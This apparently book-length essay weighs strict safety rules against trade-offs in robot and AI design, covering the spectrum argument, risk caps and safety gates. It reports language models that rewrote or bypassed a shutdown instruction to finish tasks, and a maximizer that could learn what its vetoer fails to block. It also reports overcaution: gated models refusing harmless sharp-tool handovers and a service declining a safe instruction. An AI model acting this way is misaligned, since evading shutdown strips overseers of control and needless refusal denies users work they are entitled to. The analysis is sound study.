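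The experiment is good evidence about what people will forgive. Raz could welcome it, since participants seem to have treated the hesitation itself as a sign that something was wrong with the administrator. But people can condemn a decision that is right. A million dollars' worth of equipment and doctors might save several children whom the story doesn't mention, in which case the taboo choice was a tragic one all along. Tetlock later found that people object less to such trades when someone redescribes them in this way. If a few words about where the money goes can change whether people see a trade as forbidden or only tragic, their outrage isn't tracking a fixed fact about what can be traded.

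Robot designers can probably expect the same reaction to a table of losses like Derner's, which gives the number of unnecessary questions that are as bad as one unsafe act. A robot without such a table may take greater risks, but its maker never has to publish that number.

### From a death to a headache

The *spectrum argument* tries to refute untradeable values without relying on how people behave. Norcross's version lines up harms from death, through severe mutilation, broken ankles and mild sprains, to mild headaches. We can add as many harms in between as we like, so that each is only slightly less bad than the last. The argument then needs two premises:

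1. For any number of cases of one harm, some larger number of cases of the next harm is worse.
2. If X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z.

Norcross also gives a two-step version. A million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, so ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death. The second step requires only that 10,000 mild headaches are worse than one broken leg.

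The first premise is stronger than it looks. People often put the argument more simply, as the claim that enough of each harm outweighs *one* case of the harm before it. That isn't sufficient. Suppose total badness works like this, with each further headache counting half as much as the one before:

| Harm | 1 case | 2 cases | 3 cases | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 6 | 12 | 18 | no limit |
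| Sprained ankle | 3 | 6 | 9 | no limit |
| Headache | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.375 | always below 5 |

Three sprains are worse than a broken leg, and two headaches are worse than a sprain, so enough of each harm outweighs one case of the next more serious harm. Yet no number of headaches is worse than a broken leg. The first two comparisons don't imply that enough headaches would outweigh the leg, because it takes three sprains to do that, and no number of headaches outweighs three sprains.

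The argument's supporters can reply by matching ten people with headaches to each of the three people with sprains. If ten headaches are worse than one sprain, each group of ten outweighs its sprain, so thirty headaches should outweigh all three sprains. Anyone who rejects this has to say that a headache in one group counts for less because people in the other groups have headaches too.

### Where the sequence could break

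Norcross considers two ways to block the conclusion. The first is to hold that death is worse than any number of lesser harms. This implies that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which few people believe once they consider it. The second is to hold that some harm less serious than death is worse than any number of still lesser harms, which seems even less plausible.

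The second option is to give up transitivity. Norcross imagines a driver whose runaway trolley can go down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then every track is worse than one of the others, and the driver has no right choice.

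Some philosophers think we have such preferences anyway. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, a person wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds too little electric current to feel and earns the person $10,000, so they always accept. At 1,000, they have $10 million but are in so much pain that they would give back all the money to return to 0. Norcross answers that if someone isn't screaming at 0 but is at 1,000, the steps between can't all have made no difference. Some must have made the person worse off, even if they can't identify which ones by introspection. Designers who treat small increases in injury risk as ties could make the same mistake if their robot takes each new route as the baseline for the next comparison.

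Defenders of superior values usually reject the first premise instead. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two versions of this view in *Value Superiority*. A good is *strongly* superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is *weakly* superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. For harms, "worse" replaces "better". In the table, a broken leg is strongly superior to a headache, while a sprain is only weakly superior, because it takes two sprains to be worse than any number of headaches.

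The philosopher James Griffin defended the weak version for goods within one life. He thought that fifty years with close relationships, some understanding and real accomplishments are better than any number of years in which none of these is possible and simple pleasures only just outweigh the pain. In his view, each extra year keeps its full value however many there are, but their total never reaches that of the fifty good years. He called this "the suspension of addition".

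Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if one good is superior to another, strongly or weakly, and a series of slight worsenings leads from the first to the second, then somewhere in the series one good is weakly superior to the next, although it is only marginally better. Their earlier paper, *Millian superiorities* (2005), also shows that no good in the series has to be strongly superior to the next, even if the first is strongly superior to the last. The unavoidable break between neighbouring goods is therefore less drastic than critics had suggested. In the table, one sprain is only slightly worse than one headache, and the break appears only when there are at least two sprains.

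Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that one can use the result to argue against superiority, or conclude that superiority isn't such a radical difference. How implausible a break looks may depend on the series. In Griffin's example, the poor life has no relationships or accomplishments, so there might be a natural break where those goods disappear. It is harder to find one between ankle injuries that differ only slightly in severity, particularly when they happen to different people. The table gets its break by giving each further headache half the weight of the one before, even though the millionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's.

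A hospital that wants deaths and serious injuries to be beyond trade, but not bruises, has to draw a line on a continuous scale of severity. Two injuries that a doctor could hardly tell apart will then fall on opposite sides of it. Critics object to caps for this reason, and it is a real drawback, but it doesn't make caps contradictory.

### Absolute constraints without absolutist ethics

Someone convinced by the spectrum argument may still have a reason to build a machine that refuses certain trades. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that absolute constraints would make advanced AI systems safer, without taking a position on whether absolutism is true.

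The central argument for prohibiting some actions outright is that a system whose goals favour something terrible is probably faulty. Suppose that, before observing a system, we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would want it to kill millions of innocent people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that its goals have gone wrong in a way that favours doing so. If we then discover that its goals do favour the killing, it is about a thousand times more likely that they are faulty than that the killing is what we would want. A prohibition will therefore almost always correct an error. A convinced utilitarian could accept this, much as a person who trusts their own judgement might still give a friend their car keys before a party.

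Constraints could also restrain a system that calculates value correctly. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times happier. A system that maximises wellbeing would count replacing us as an improvement by a factor of 100,000. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. But if that belief is false, an intelligent system may find evidence against it, or draw other false and dangerous conclusions from it. A constraint lets the system hold true beliefs about value without acting on them.

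One of Barrington's proposed designs has two parts. A *maximizer* looks for the action with the highest reward, and a *vetoer*, trained separately, refuses any action that carries an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The maximizer can affect the world only through the vetoer, so it should learn to stop proposing what the vetoer will block. In another design, training punishes the risk itself. A system that prescribes a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient loses reward even when the patient recovers. (How large a risk has to be before a constraint applies is a separate problem for every strict rule.)

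Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about shutting a system down. They describe an experiment in which some language models, warned that they were about to be shut down, rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction so that they could finish their tasks. If obeying the instruction is one term in a sum, a valuable enough task outweighs it, so they rank obeying the shutdown instruction above every task. The ranking requires only the aim of building a machine that people can stop, not a claim that obedience has a higher kind of value.

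These arguments depend on describing the forbidden acts correctly. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they killed themselves. A maximizer that learns what the vetoer blocks could also learn what it fails to block, and Barrington says little about that.

The central argument also weakens quickly as the act becomes less extreme, because it only works if we are nearly certain that we would never want the act done. It gives the hospital a good reason to forbid its robot from ever pushing someone down a staircase, but no reason to forbid Route A, which a sensible hospital might well choose.

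## How strict rules handle small probabilities of harm

A hospital can forbid its robot to push people down staircases, but it cannot rule out accidents, because a wheel may lock or a visitor may step backwards out of a doorway. A robot that ranks avoiding injury above everything else will accept any delay to make injury even slightly less likely. If staying on its charger is safest, it will stay there, unless the rule also counts harm to patients who don't get their medicine.

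*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan as saying that people who live by such a rule would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". The safest agent in the grid-world tests by Skalse and colleagues had much the same problem and earned no reward.

### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory rules out this behaviour with the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z must be exactly as good as Y. Let X be a delivery in 4 minutes, Y a delivery in 21 minutes, and Z an injury. For someone who considers the injury a million times as bad as the extra 17 minutes, the fast delivery with a one-in-a-million chance of injury is exactly as good as the slow, safe one.

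Under strict priority, no probability of injury makes the two deliveries equally good. The slow one is better if the fast one carries any chance of injury, and the fast one is better if that chance is exactly zero.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms. Each outcome then has a list of utilities instead of one, and we compare the averages of the lists in strict order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this result to agents that make a series of decisions. They assume that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences contain no cycles. They also use three further axioms:

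- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- **Memorylessness.** Past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, except for events after which nothing makes any difference.
- **Safety First.** One outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it.

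If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the agent needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and a value for everything else. It looks at the second number only when the first is tied. The second number builds up step by step:

value = (probability that the rest of the trip is safe) × (reward now) + *γ* × (value of the rest)

where *γ* is a positive multiplier on later rewards. A reward of 10 counts as 9 if the rest of the trip has a 90% chance of being safe, because the unsafe outcome cancels whatever the agent earned before it.

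Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if the problem is finite and the multipliers are below 1, some deterministic policy is best from every starting point. Such a policy may not exist when a rule caps the average of some quantity, because these caps violate independence as well as continuity. Under the hospital's cap of 0.20 on the average injury score, Route D is better than Route A, because A exceeds the cap. Independence requires D to stay ahead when both options are mixed with D in the same proportion. But the mixture of A and D that just meets the cap is better than always taking D, because it is faster.

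A robot that puts safety strictly first can therefore be consistent. But it would still stay on its charger, because the Safety First axiom applies to every probability of harm above zero. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded, and that these objectives may be uncommon in practice.

### A cap on the probability

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying a strict rule to an act that might break it. One is to forbid the act if there is any chance of a violation. Huemer points out that almost anything a person does might break some promise they have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything. Another is to apply the rule only when a violation is certain, but then it would hardly ever apply.

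The obvious repair is to forbid an act only if its probability of violating the rule exceeds a threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a problem for this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) summarise their main case in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. A skier, who may or may not be acting deliberately, is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier.

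Suppose a rule permits shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and two skiers on separate slopes each have a 9% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.

Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off.

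### A million trips

Suppose each of the hospital's deliveries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, and the hospital forbids anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury. The chance of at least one injury in *n* deliveries is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| What the hospital counts | Trips | Chance of at least one injury | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 | 0.0001% | Yes |
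| One robot for a year | 10,000 | 1.0% | No |
| 100 robots for a year | 1,000,000 | 63% | No |
| 100 robots for ten years | 10,000,000 | 99.995% | No |

Each trip is a thousand times safer than the cap requires, yet even one robot's work over a year would exceed it. If the robot keeps a running total of the risk, it has to stop after 1,000 trips, or about five weeks, although the next trip is no more dangerous than the first. To keep the whole fleet within the cap for a year, the hospital would have to reduce the risk of each trip to about one in a billion. If it then doubled the number of trips, it would have to halve that risk.

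Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts. A court might convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted level, but over millions of trials it would still almost certainly punish someone innocent. Adding up risk separately for each agent also has odd results. One jury might need to be only 95% sure of guilt, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. A hospital could reset its robots' totals by replacing each machine with an identical one every five weeks. If the total covered everyone's robots, a machine in one town might have to stop because of deliveries in another.

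The 63% also depends on the trips being independent. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance that all the robots shared a defect that injures someone on every trip, the chance of at least one injury in the year would be one in a million. That is well within the cap, although the defect would cause a million injuries. The expected number of injuries is one in both cases.

### Capping each person's risk

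A right not to be injured belongs to each person separately, so perhaps the cap should apply to each person's risk. If the fleet's risk falls evenly on 50,000 patients, visitors and staff, each has roughly a 1-in-50,000 chance of injury in a year, and the cap would allow the fleet to run. A porter who bore the whole risk of 10,000 trips would have a 1% chance of injury, which the cap would forbid. This distinction seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on the number of robots or hospitals.

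In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a just war in several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The rule caps each person's risk at 10%. The soldier could shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities has more than a 10% chance of dying, so the rule permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man.

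A hospital that caps each person's risk of injury at one in a thousand could have to reject a system that exposes one porter to slightly more than that, and accept one that is certain to injure ten people chosen at random from 50,000, because each person's risk would be only one in 5,000. A cap on individual risk helps prevent unfair exposure, but the hospital also needs some limit on total harm.

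### Ignoring negligible risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations if we take more of our tools from decision theory. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains the two main tools. (This is Martin Smith, not the Michael Smith who wrote with Jackson.)

One is a list of utilities like Hausner's, in place of an infinite penalty for death. Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three medicines that will all cure a patient but have a 0.2, 0.01 or 0.00000001 chance of killing them. With an infinite penalty, all three have the same infinitely bad expected utility, so the doctor may choose any of them. With a list, the doctor compares the chances of death directly and must choose the third. The other tool is a threshold below which a risk is *de minimis*, or small enough to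 ignore. Together they give a rule along these lines:

1. Score each possible outcome separately for deaths and for lesser harms.
2. Ignore any outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Average the remaining scores by probability, keeping the two kinds separate.
4. Choose the action with the best average for deaths, and use lesser harms only to break ties.

If the hospital applies the rule for deaths to injuries, the robot can now leave its charger. It ignores the one-in-a-million chance of injury on each trip and picks the fastest route. But a manager deciding whether to run the fleet for a year cannot ignore the 63% chance of an injury in that time, and must reject the fleet if any alternative has a lower chance. The rule can therefore permit each trip but forbid a year of them. Lee-Stronach's later *Morality, Uncertainty* distinguishes types of non-consequentialism that critics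 had treated as one and proves possibility and impossibility results about them, so an objection to one type may not apply to another.

Barrington has four criticisms of ignoring improbable outcomes, and all of them matter for robots.

What the rule permits can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and they ignore probabilities below 0.003. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he must not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 civilians, each with a probability of 0.002. She ignores both possibilities and fires. In the same way, a robot's software could ignore the risk of a collision by listing each possible point of contact on the robot as a separate outcome.

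Once the robot ignores an outcome, its choices no longer depend on how likely or how bad that outcome is. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of injury the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, and a risk of one injury the same as an equal risk of a hundred. This makes other decisions worse too, because an agent that gives an outcome zero probability should refuse every bet on it. Buying a padded bumper is a bet on collisions, so a hospital that gives them zero probability would reject the bumper as a waste of money.

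Barrington's alternative, *Filtered Maximization*, scores each outcome by how well it respects the agent's duties. It removes every act whose expected duty score is too low, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value overall. Boris and Doris now get the same answer, since both missiles would kill 0.4 civilians on average. The fleet is still a problem, because the hospital will let through any number of trips if it filters each one separately, and will have to stop the fleet at some point if it filters the total.

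Barrington reports that Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach have also proposed a limit on how much lesser benefits can count in total, however many there are. Suppose all the time that robots could ever save counts for less than one injury. The first few thousand deliveries may be worth their risk, but a million deliveries, which cause one injury on average, cannot be. This approach does assess the deliveries as a whole, but it means that later patients' time counts for less than earlier patients' time.

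Smith defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A well-maintained brake failing would need one, but a bump in a packed corridor would not. If every possible injury on every trip is abnormal, then "at least one injury" is abnormal too, because it is only as normal as the most normal of those injuries. The risk is therefore negligible for both the single trip and the fleet, which satisfies Huemer's principle. But if the idea applies to fleets in this way, it has the serious drawback that the hospital could treat a 63% or even a 99.995% chance of injury as negligible.

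Huemer would give up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of that violation has weight *pW*. A million trips, each with a one-in-a-million chance of injury, then add up to *W*, the same as one certain injury. The total is the same whether the hospital counts by trip, robot or fleet.

A designer who wants to keep a cap could put it on expected injuries per trip. If the expected number of injuries on every trip is below one in 100,000, so is the average over any number of trips, and the cap never forbids a combination of trips that it permits individually. But this cap would allow any number of injuries if the fleet made enough deliveries, and many people wanted the strict rule to prevent that.

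### A risk measure for each rule

Rulebooks rank some rules above others, and the risk-aware version gives each rule its own risk measure and its own cap. The choice of measure matters a great deal in Wongpiromsarn's example of the car travelling at 15 metres per second, if the pedestrians are still on the pavement. If the car keeps its speed, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, a pedestrian may think it is giving way and step out, so the chance rises to 1%, but the impact is slower. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

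| Plan | Score if it hits someone | Average | Average of worst 1% | Average of worst 0.1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

*Worst-case risk* is the score of the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average score over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs is ten runs. If the car keeps its speed, one of those ten is a collision, so the average is 225/10 = 22.5. If it slows gently, all ten are collisions and the average is higher, so keeping speed is safer by this measure. Slowing gently is safer when judged by the worst 0.1% or the worst case, even though it is ten times as likely to hit someone.

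For the hospital, worst-case risk would bring back the original problem, because an injury is possible on every trip. A third measure, *value at risk*, is the level that the score stays at or below with a chosen probability. At 99.9%, the value at risk of keeping speed is zero, so the plan passes even with a cap of zero. That cap is equivalent to capping the probability of a collision at 0.1%, the threshold Huemer criticised.

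The emergency stop and the swerve still avoid a collision, but they break lower rules. The best plan is to slow gently with a worst-case cap of 200 and no allowance for leaving the lane, and to brake with a cap of zero. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for every choice of measure and cap.

### Merging onto a highway

In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published a method for finding the best policy under such a rulebook. For each rule, the policy has an excess risk:

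excess = max(risk − cap, 0)

The method compares these excesses in strict order of priority, much as thresholded lexicographic ordering does, so a policy that meets the safety caps can then be optimized for comfort.

The main test is a simulated five-second merge between two vehicles, with all three travelling at about 15 metres per second. The other drivers may respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. Wongpiromsarn drew 200 random scenarios and used the same ones to judge every policy. The search began with a smooth path that took no account of the other vehicles:

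| Rule, from highest to lowest | Risk measure | Cap | Excess at start | Excess at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid overlapping another vehicle | Average of worst 5% | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Don't make the vehicle behind brake hard | Average of worst 10% | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Keep a three-second gap | Average of worst 10% | 2.0 s short | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate and turn comfortably | No uncertainty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

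The rulebook also uses minimax for collisions and for gaps, taking the worse of the front and rear scores, and it combines acceleration and turning in a weighted sum.

The search had 50 milliseconds and found its final policy within the first 22. These times exclude the simulations that measure the risks, which the search called about 370 times per run. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a neural network would usually replace the simulations in practice. The test did not compare the method with another planner, so it shows that the method can work quickly but not that it merges better than others.

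The collision cap allows some collisions. The worst 5% of 200 scenarios is ten scenarios, so a policy that overlapped another vehicle by 0.15 metres in one of them and had no overlap in the other nine would average 0.015 metres. Because the starting path already met the cap, the search did not optimise for lower collision risk. The sample is also too small to detect rare accidents reliably. If a merge had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, 200 scenarios would contain no crash about 82% of the time. Wongpiromsarn says that the method's guarantees don't yet account for this sampling error.

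Risk-aware rulebooks avoid paralysis because lower rules can affect the choice once the risks under the higher ones are within their caps. They don't remove the objection about many small risks, because a cap on each merge can still allow a large total risk over a million merges. The designer could instead apply the rule to the whole fleet, but the result would again depend on the choice of risk measure.

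With value at risk at 95%, each hospital trip has a risk of zero injuries, but the fleet's million trips in a year have a risk of three, which is a numerical example of Huemer's problem. This can't happen with CVaR, because the risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks. Each trip averages 0.00002 injuries over its worst 5% of outcomes, which adds up to 20 for the million trips, while the fleet averages about 3.5 over the worst 5% of outcomes for the year. A hospital can therefore set a cap on the fleet's CVaR for the year, divide it by the number of trips, and know that the fleet will stay within the cap if every trip stays within its share. The hospital still has to choose the cap, and if it buys another hundred robots, it must halve every trip's share or accept more injuries.

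## What refusing to trade costs in efficiency

If a hospital halves the risk it allows on each trip, its robots will probably take longer over their deliveries. The *price* of a rule is the task performance a robot loses by following it, compared with the best it could do without the rule. (Some rules also take longer to compute, as planning by the largest weighted cost does, but that is a separate expense.)

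The hospital wants its medicine delivered quickly, and the fastest of the four routes is A, at 4 minutes. A weighted sum with equal weights selects A, so it adds no delay. Minimax selects C, which takes 4 minutes longer than A. An injury cap of 0.20 selects D, which takes 9 minutes longer than A, and a strict ranking with injury first selects B, which takes 17 minutes longer.

### How slack sets the price

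A designer can lower the price of a strict ranking by allowing slack. Suppose injury comes first and delay second, and the robot treats routes as tied on injury if they are within the slack of the best score, 0.10:

| Slack on injury | Route | Delay score | Journey | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 0.90 | 21 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.08 | D | 0.50 | 13 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 0.15 | C | 0.25 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
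| 0.20 | A | 0.05 | 4 minutes | None |

Over 10,000 deliveries a year, a robot that always took Route B would spend about 2,800 more hours in the corridors than one that always took Route A. Not counting loading and return trips, the hospital would need about five robots on Route B to do the work of one on Route A.

Choosing the slack is also a trade. A hospital that allows 0.08 gives up 0.08 of injury score to save 8 minutes, but refuses to give up another 0.12 to save 9 more. It therefore values 0.01 of injury score at between 45 seconds and a minute of delay.

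But the slack doesn't fix that rate for other days. As with a cap, the robot would use its whole risk allowance to save 12 seconds.

A robot that learns by trial and error may also be unable to use a large slack. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the slack-based method of Skalse and colleagues requires very small values, so a designer who uses it may have to accept an efficiency loss near the top of the table.

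### What safety gates cost in tests

In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) counted how often a safety gate let robots move. A four-legged robot with a camera shared what it saw with a small robot car that had no camera. Language models described the scene and proposed actions. The gate then calculated everywhere each robot could reach within the next 1.5 seconds, and approved a movement only if that whole region was free of obstacles, inside a corridor of usable floor, and clear of the other robot.

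| Scene | Decisions | Motion approved |
|---|---|---|
| Office with a clear path | 720 | 56.4% |
| Corridor that a pedestrian enters | 421 | 47.7% |
| Person at close range throughout | 451 | 37.9% |
| Stairwell | 361 | 0% |

The stairwell had no obstacles for the robot to hit, so a check for obstacles alone would have approved all 361 movements towards the descending stairs. The gate refused them because the stairs were outside the corridor of usable floor. Keeping the robot from falling downstairs sacrifices no useful performance, so a low approval rate does not necessarily mean a large loss of efficiency.

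The office result looks more like excessive caution. The gate refused 43.6% of the time, although the system's risk monitor rated the scene as safe in 92.2% of decisions. So at least a third of all decisions were refusals in a scene the monitor rated as safe. But the monitor also rated the stairwell as safe almost half the time, so we can't use its ratings to identify which refusals were needless.

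Dwedar and colleagues warn that the approval rates depend on the scenes and don't measure the method's performance. They expect lower rates in more crowded rooms. The whole test lasted 65 seconds and included no run with the gate off, so we can't tell how much time the gate added.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared robot arms with and without gates. The arms were controlled by general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One gate reviews the instruction, another reviews each proposed action, and a third reviews steps that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Some of the test instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others were harmless, but the robot could meet a hazard while following them, such as a laptop that it might carry a drink over.

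Each model attempted 92 simulated tasks three times. In the table, the first figure in each cell is without the gates and the second is with them. The last column is what remains after harmful runs and safe successes:

| Model | Harm | Safe success | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 9.8% → 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 9.4% → 19.9% |
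| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 15.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | 15.6% → 36.2% |

Safe successes rose for every model with the gates on, but this measure can hide lost efficiency because it counts refusing a harmful instruction as a success and counts a run as harmful even if the robot finished the job. The last column gives a better idea of the loss. GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs fell by 11.2 percentage points, but its safe successes rose by only 1.8. The other 9.4 points became unfinished jobs, a trade-off most people would gladly accept.

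For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gates lengthened the average run by only 1.66%, from 245 seconds to 249.

Zhu and colleagues also ran 13 tasks on a real arm, once each. With the gates on, four of the five models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded safely on 11 tasks and caused no harm. Without the gates, they succeeded on six to nine. None of them managed the other two tasks, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In many runs the arm never began the task. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, and Zhu and colleagues call the difference the "Human-Presence Gap". Refusing these tasks may make a robot very safe, but it also makes the robot useless as an assistant to someone who needs sharp tools handed to them, such as a surgeon.

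A harm rate of zero can mean little by itself. The Dream API, a commercial service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded safely in only 28.2% of them. In one task, after the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it didn't carry out even a safe instruction to place a plate. Poor performance doesn't guarantee safety either. Another service, RoboAPI, never succeeded safely and caused harm in 59% of its runs.

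### Putting one person first

Giving priority to a particular person also reduces efficiency. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a rescue robot that helps to organise an evacuation. In one test, a child and another person needed help, and only one survivor was free to give it. A strategy that only minimised the time taken didn't consistently improve the child's chance of rescue. Requiring the robot to put the child first raised that chance substantially, with a "modest increase in task duration".

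The efficiency lost under such a rule presumably depends on where people are. If the child is nearer, putting the child first may lose no time, but if the child is at the far end of the building, the other person has to wait much longer.

Another limit had little effect on efficiency. In a larger simulation with 800 evacuees and nine professional responders, the robot called the responders less often than one that always called them, with no significant difference in evacuation time. It could often ask another survivor to help instead. These results depend on assumptions about how willing people are to help in an emergency, which Lestingi and colleagues plan to check against data from real events.

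### Why robots stop altogether

A strict limit can sometimes keep a robot from doing its task at all. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had to finish a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. Some agents had a threshold on disturbance and ranked staying within it above finishing the task. These agents could balance the two well, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful, because every action that would finish the task carried too much risk of crossing the threshold.

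One of the tasks shows how this can happen. An agent has to deliver two bottles across three squares. It can carry one at a time safely, but if it carries both, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square. The chance of dropping at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the limit were 20%, an agent that had already picked up both bottles would have no acceptable way to deliver them. An agent that is still learning also makes random moves, which add to the risk. The problem tends to disappear as the random moves become rarer, so in this task refusing to trade mostly slows learning.

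Even after training, robots can get stuck in crowds, which engineers call the *freezing robot problem*. A robot that plans several seconds ahead has to allow for everywhere each person might walk. The further ahead it looks, the larger those areas become, until they cover a whole corridor and every way forward seems unsafe. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, but many planning algorithms don't account for this.

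Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested a remedy in a simulated arena three metres square, comparing their trained robot with ORCA, a standard planner that assumes everyone will do half the work of avoiding a collision. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, the share of runs in which ORCA reached its goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and it froze more often. The trained robot's share fell from 96.2% to 86.4%, and the robot was frozen less than 1% of the time. The most crowded test had 2.3 people per square metre, which according to the paper is slightly denser than a hospital corridor can get at a shift change.

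The trained robot avoided freezing partly by trading away personal space in dense crowds. Its reward penalized it for coming close to people, but this penalty weakened as more people surrounded it. When the team kept the penalty at full strength, collision-free success in the densest crowd fell to 80.4%. The penalty for an actual collision didn't weaken as the crowd grew.

A robot can also give up too much safety to keep moving. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. Above about one person per 60 square metres, the robot could no longer find a path that stayed at least 1.2 metres from everyone. It went closer to people to keep making progress, and with 50 people it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

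### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped robot can block a stretcher, and a driverless car that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance. Because stopping isn't always safe, a designer can't treat it as the answer to every doubt or assume that it only loses time.

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, tested what happens when a robot stops for people who keep walking. Their service robot had learned to cross a simulated room, and they added a rule that made it stop driving forward when it estimated that contact with someone was too close. They varied how many seconds away that contact had to be. With ten pedestrians, the results were:

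| Stop if contact is closer than | Reached goal | Collided with a pedestrian | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 seconds | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 seconds | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The most cautious rule made the robot fail more often and nearly doubled its collisions, because pedestrians walked into it while it stood still. The mildest rule helped slightly.

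The result depends heavily on the behavior of the simulated people, who steer around a robot in front of them but don't slow down for it. Malmir and colleagues say that a temporary stop would be the safer way to fail among real people. The robot's training also discouraged waiting, because it penalized running out of time as much as hitting somebody. The test shows that a designer can't assume a stop rule reduces harm without checking what other people will do, but it doesn't show that hospital robots should keep moving when in doubt.

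Stopping a robot on a factory floor is usually safe, but it reduces production. *Separation rules* make a robot arm slow down or stop when someone comes too close. The distance has to cover how far the person can walk before the arm has stopped, plus how far the arm itself travels in that time. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres.

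Suppose people cross that line 12 times an hour and each crossing stops the arm for 15 seconds. The arm loses three minutes an hour, or 5% of its working time. Moving a walkway further from the arm could reduce that loss, and so could better brakes, because an arm that stops sooner needs less distance. Neither change would alter the rule or require anyone to accept more risk.

### Robots that learn within their limits

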